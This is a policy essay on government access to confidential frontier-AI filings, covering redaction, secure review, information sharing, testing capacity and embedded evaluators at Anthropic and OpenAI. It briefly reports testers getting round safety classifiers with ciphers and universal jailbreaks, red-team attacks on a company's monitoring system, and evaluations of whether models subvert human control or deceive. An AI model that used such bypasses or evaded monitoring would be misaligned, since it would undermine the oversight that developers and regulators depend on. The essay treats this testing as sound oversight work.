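Limits on use, such as those in the EU's Article 78, restrict what the government itself can do with a filing. An AI law could go further and forbid officials to use filings in procurement or trade disputes. Such a ban would be hard to enforce, because officials who have read a filing cannot forget it when they negotiate a contract. Assigning safety and procurement to separate staff would help.

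Another approach is to write a short public version of a filing and a complete, confidential one. On 2 June, OpenAI proposed a federal framework under which companies would publish safety reports with "appropriate redactions" for security and trade secrets. Khan (2026) argues in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, that these categories are broad enough to let companies withhold almost anything if only the public version exists. The yearly audit in OpenAI's plan would not solve this, because the auditor would check whether the company followed its own framework, not whether its report was complete. Khan recommends that companies file an unredacted copy with a regulator and that someone be assigned to settle disputes over redactions.

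The strictest option is to have officials read the material on the company's premises, so that the government holds no copy for anyone to steal. Even small organisations are attacked. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key giving access to public models and had later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

When officials read documents on a company's premises, the company can see which ones they open and may guess what they suspect. Officials also have nothing to show a judge if the company later changes a document. A digital fingerprint would solve this second problem. The company could keep the document and send the regulator only the fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file. Changing even one letter of the file produces a different code, so the regulator could detect any later alteration.

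A sensible arrangement would combine these protections. Dates, compute and test scores could go to the agency's own secure system, because staff need them every day. Training methods and detailed security findings could stay at the company, with a fingerprint on file.

### Whether officials may pass it on

An AI regulator will probably need help from health officials when it learns of a biological danger, and from the cyber agency when it learns of a security gap. Khan points out that the US government has classified intelligence and weapons expertise that no company can match, but lacks workable ways to apply them to AI models. The obstacles include security clearances and rules on sharing data, and Khan thinks overcoming them may be harder than gathering the intelligence.

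The case for sharing filings with allies is similar. A company can train a model in one country and sell it in thirty others, and anyone who stole it could use it anywhere. If each government had to collect its own filings, companies would answer the same questions many times, and small countries might get no answers at all.

However, every extra copy of a filing is another target for theft, and every extra agency has its own reasons for wanting the information. Police forces want evidence, armed forces want capabilities, and allies have their own AI companies to promote. A company that cannot predict who will read its filing has good reason to make it vague.

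Anthropic declined to let the UK AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, and people familiar with the matter told the *Financial Times* that the decision caused concern in the government (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). British officials could still have learned something about the model if a US agency had tested it and been free to share the results. But pre-release testing is also voluntary in the United States, so a company that wanted to keep a model from one government might have responded by showing less to both. Agencies can share information more safely where the law requires companies to file.

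Officials could reduce the conflict by sharing warnings more freely than files. In Larkmoor's case, the cyber agency needs to know that a model with unusual hacking skill is due to enter internal use on 20 May, but it doesn't need the training data or the board paper. Sharing the rest of the filing could require the company's consent, just as US agencies generally need consent to share merger files abroad. The rules could make an exception for emergencies and require a record of every transfer.

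### A deadline and too few testers

The US agency most likely to read AI filings is CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body. CAISI and the UK institute have both found problems that companies missed. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI gave both bodies non-public versions of their classifiers, the programs that detect and block dangerous requests. Government testers found several ways around the classifiers, including requests hidden in ciphers and "universal jailbreaks", which defeat the safeguards on many kinds of question. The companies used the findings to strengthen their defences.

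The two institutes began with very different resources. The British government announced £100 million in 2023 for the task force that became its institute, while Congress allowed CAISI's predecessor up to $10 million in 2024. Those figures are too old to show what either institute can do now. For comparison, METR raised about $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August 2026.

Funding and staff matter more when the law sets a deadline. Under OpenAI's June proposal, CAISI would have to evaluate each frontier model before release, but it could not block a release, and the developer could proceed if CAISI did not finish in time. Khan concludes that such a review binds a company only in proportion to CAISI's capacity. If the agency had too few testers, the mandatory review would in practice be voluntary.

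Recent assessments give a rough idea of how much staff time a review takes. METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for 11 weeks to study one question at Anthropic, or about 28 staff-weeks. Apollo Research, another evaluator, has assigned six people to OpenAI for four months, or about 104 staff-weeks. Suppose a full review of a new model takes 100 staff-weeks and the law allows 60 days. Each tester can then contribute about 8.6 weeks before the deadline.

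| Testers available | Models that arrive together | Reviews finished in time |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 1 |
| 12 | 5 | 1 |
| 30 | 5 | 2 |
| 59 | 5 | 5 |
| 30, starting 60 days earlier | 5 | 5 |

Companies may well release models at about the same time, because they often respond to competitors' launches with their own. With 30 testers, three of the five models would go on sale without a completed review. Companies could even learn to release models when the agency was busiest.

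The last row supports notification during training. If officials know two months ahead that five models are coming, they can build test environments, hire specialists and examine checkpoints before the 60 days begin. The figure is optimistic because it depends on testers doing about half of the work before the models are finished. But hiring another 29 testers would probably cost far more than reading five short notices.

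Khan notes that there are only about five frontier companies, and suggests that a government team could assess them faster and more independently than the private auditors OpenAI would rely on. The government would still need modern methods, access to the models, and people with experience at AI companies. Khan also observes that there is no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement, and that under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would develop the methods with the companies it measures.

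### What METR learned by looking inside

Anthropic publishes risk reports on its own models, and METR has reviewed the reports' claims about AI-accelerated research both from documents and from inside the company. This is close to a test of how written reports compare with direct access.

In a review published in May, METR (2026) found that the first report, from February 2026, did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic's evidence included a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse and people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up.

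METR had much more information for the August report. Between 12 August and 29 October, its staff saw test scores for unreleased models, training figures, staffing data and surveys, and held about 15 interviews. They did not try the unreleased models themselves. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither requested nor received access to those models, and that Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but that METR's overall access still exceeded its expectations.

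METR also received the private version of the August report. In the public version, Anthropic said AI had significantly sped up its research but had not doubled its pace. According to Brinsa, Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was a speed-up of just under two times, and it thought the true figure was more likely below that estimate than above it, but it considered an overall figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

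The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but says they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

METR published its own estimate on the same day, 5 November. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The uncertainty is large:

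| Evidence | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's benchmark index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Same index under other reasonable assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis including other companies' models | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not have been surprising |

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration in October to AI, although other causes had probably played a larger part in late 2025. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the main factor.

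Some of the evidence would have misled an official who saw it only on a form. In informal Slack polls, the company's staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR treated this as very weak evidence. A researcher who can prepare an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait weeks for the training run, so faster individual work doesn't necessarily speed up the company by the same amount. The interviews helped METR interpret the numbers.

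But METR did not need direct access for everything it found. It calculated the figure of 1.97 from the private version of the report. A regulator with that document and a competent analyst could have noticed in August that the public wording was too reassuring. This is good evidence for Khan's proposal that companies file the unredacted version.

The delay also matters. METR published its review 113 days after the date of the models it covered. If Anthropic was moving at twice its old pace, it made as much progress in those 113 days as it would previously have made in more than seven months.

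### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's assessment, but METR could say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether this affected its conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the evaluators could freely share their broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. It includes a table of the important evidence they could and could not discuss.

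Anthropic told METR that it had removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, according to Brinsa. McCandlish conceded that the redactions made the work harder to check but said they protected commercially sensitive details.

A company that has found a way to double its pace has a fair reason not to publish the method, because its rivals would like to know it and publishing it could make the whole field less safe. But this is a much weaker argument against telling a regulator that must keep the material secret.

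Outsiders had to draw their own conclusions from the redacted version. Cotra (2026) concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. Anthropic had just told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. An official who read the private report in August would have had a three-month lead on investors, so people who read such filings should not be free to trade AI shares.

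### Who pays, who redacts and who receives the result

METR did most of the assessment before its current arrangement with Anthropic began. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had started giving METR "employee-like access". Six METR employees now have Anthropic equipment, workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require certain redactions.

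Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything, because some facts would help malicious actors and others, such as compute and training details, are commercially sensitive. Evaluators are supposed to see the evidence on the public's behalf. Anthropic bars them from holding its shares or depending on it financially. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment for its assessment, only free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis.

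In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-like access. The agreements OpenAI announced on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* are narrower.

| Evaluator | Subject | Notable limit |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from the company's models and research | Anthropic can require redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in its largest reinforcement learning run | The first phase covers only that run |
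| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether anyone would notice | What employees say needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof before publication |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of the company's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | No published results on models used only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

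The nonprofit Transluce gives the clearest account of its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff will have six weeks of access from early December. They accept no payment, although OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and desks. OpenAI approves each team member, decides whether to grant further access and may request redactions. In return, Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce says its access is not "employee-like".

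Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. The rule on internal models is a serious limit because it bars Transluce from publishing the results.

Apollo Research can state when OpenAI declines to confirm something an employee said. Apollo's terms, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), let OpenAI request redactions of confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but thinks that the programme falls short of Altman's promise and that Goodfire's role looks much like contract work.

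Other researchers object to the limits on whom evaluators can talk to. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read Slack. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive discussion with anyone OpenAI has not approved in advance. OpenAI replies in MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

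Neither company appears to have promised the unredacted findings to a government. Transluce will send its complete report to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. A regulator who wanted to know what Transluce had found in an internal model would have to ask OpenAI, and might have no legal right to an answer.

### Filings and evaluators together

Evaluators inside a company can see dangers that tests at launch would miss. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model could not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures as well as its model, for example on whether its monitoring covers every place the model runs.

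The present arrangements for evaluators inside companies do not justify a company's decision to stop filing. They cover two companies, both of which agreed to them and can change the terms. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff, close social ties to AI companies and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke.

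The charge about social ties is serious, because METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong ones and that it shares a research centre with AI company employees. Still, METR publicly criticised Anthropic's February and August reports, which a captive evaluator probably wouldn't have done. The point about authority is harder to answer. Dario Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank cannot make its supervisors leave. Government evaluators like those the SAFE AI Act would create could have the same protection, if the agency could recruit them.

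Evaluators also need to know which training runs exist. METR's first assessment at OpenAI concerns the company's largest reinforcement learning run, which is a reasonable choice. But a smaller run that rewarded a model for finding software flaws might be more dangerous, and outsiders could not ask about it unless they knew it existed. A filing that listed every large run, with its dates and purpose, would let evaluators choose which to examine. It could also include the date most employees got access to each model, which Brinsa considers one of the most useful dates in METR's assessment. For a model the company never releases, that date serves in place of a launch date.

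Filings need evaluators just as much. After METR's attack on Anthropic's monitoring system, METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, each lent an employee to OpenAI for a similar three-week test. That test also revealed new vulnerabilities.

Larkmoor's filing shows how the two could work together. The company stated that people would review 70% of the model's changes to its training code. Once internal use began, an on-site evaluator could pick 50 changes at random and look up who had approved them. If the claim were true, about 35 would have a human reviewer. If only 20 did, the shortfall would be very unlikely to be due to chance, and the regulator could call Maya Ostrander the same day.
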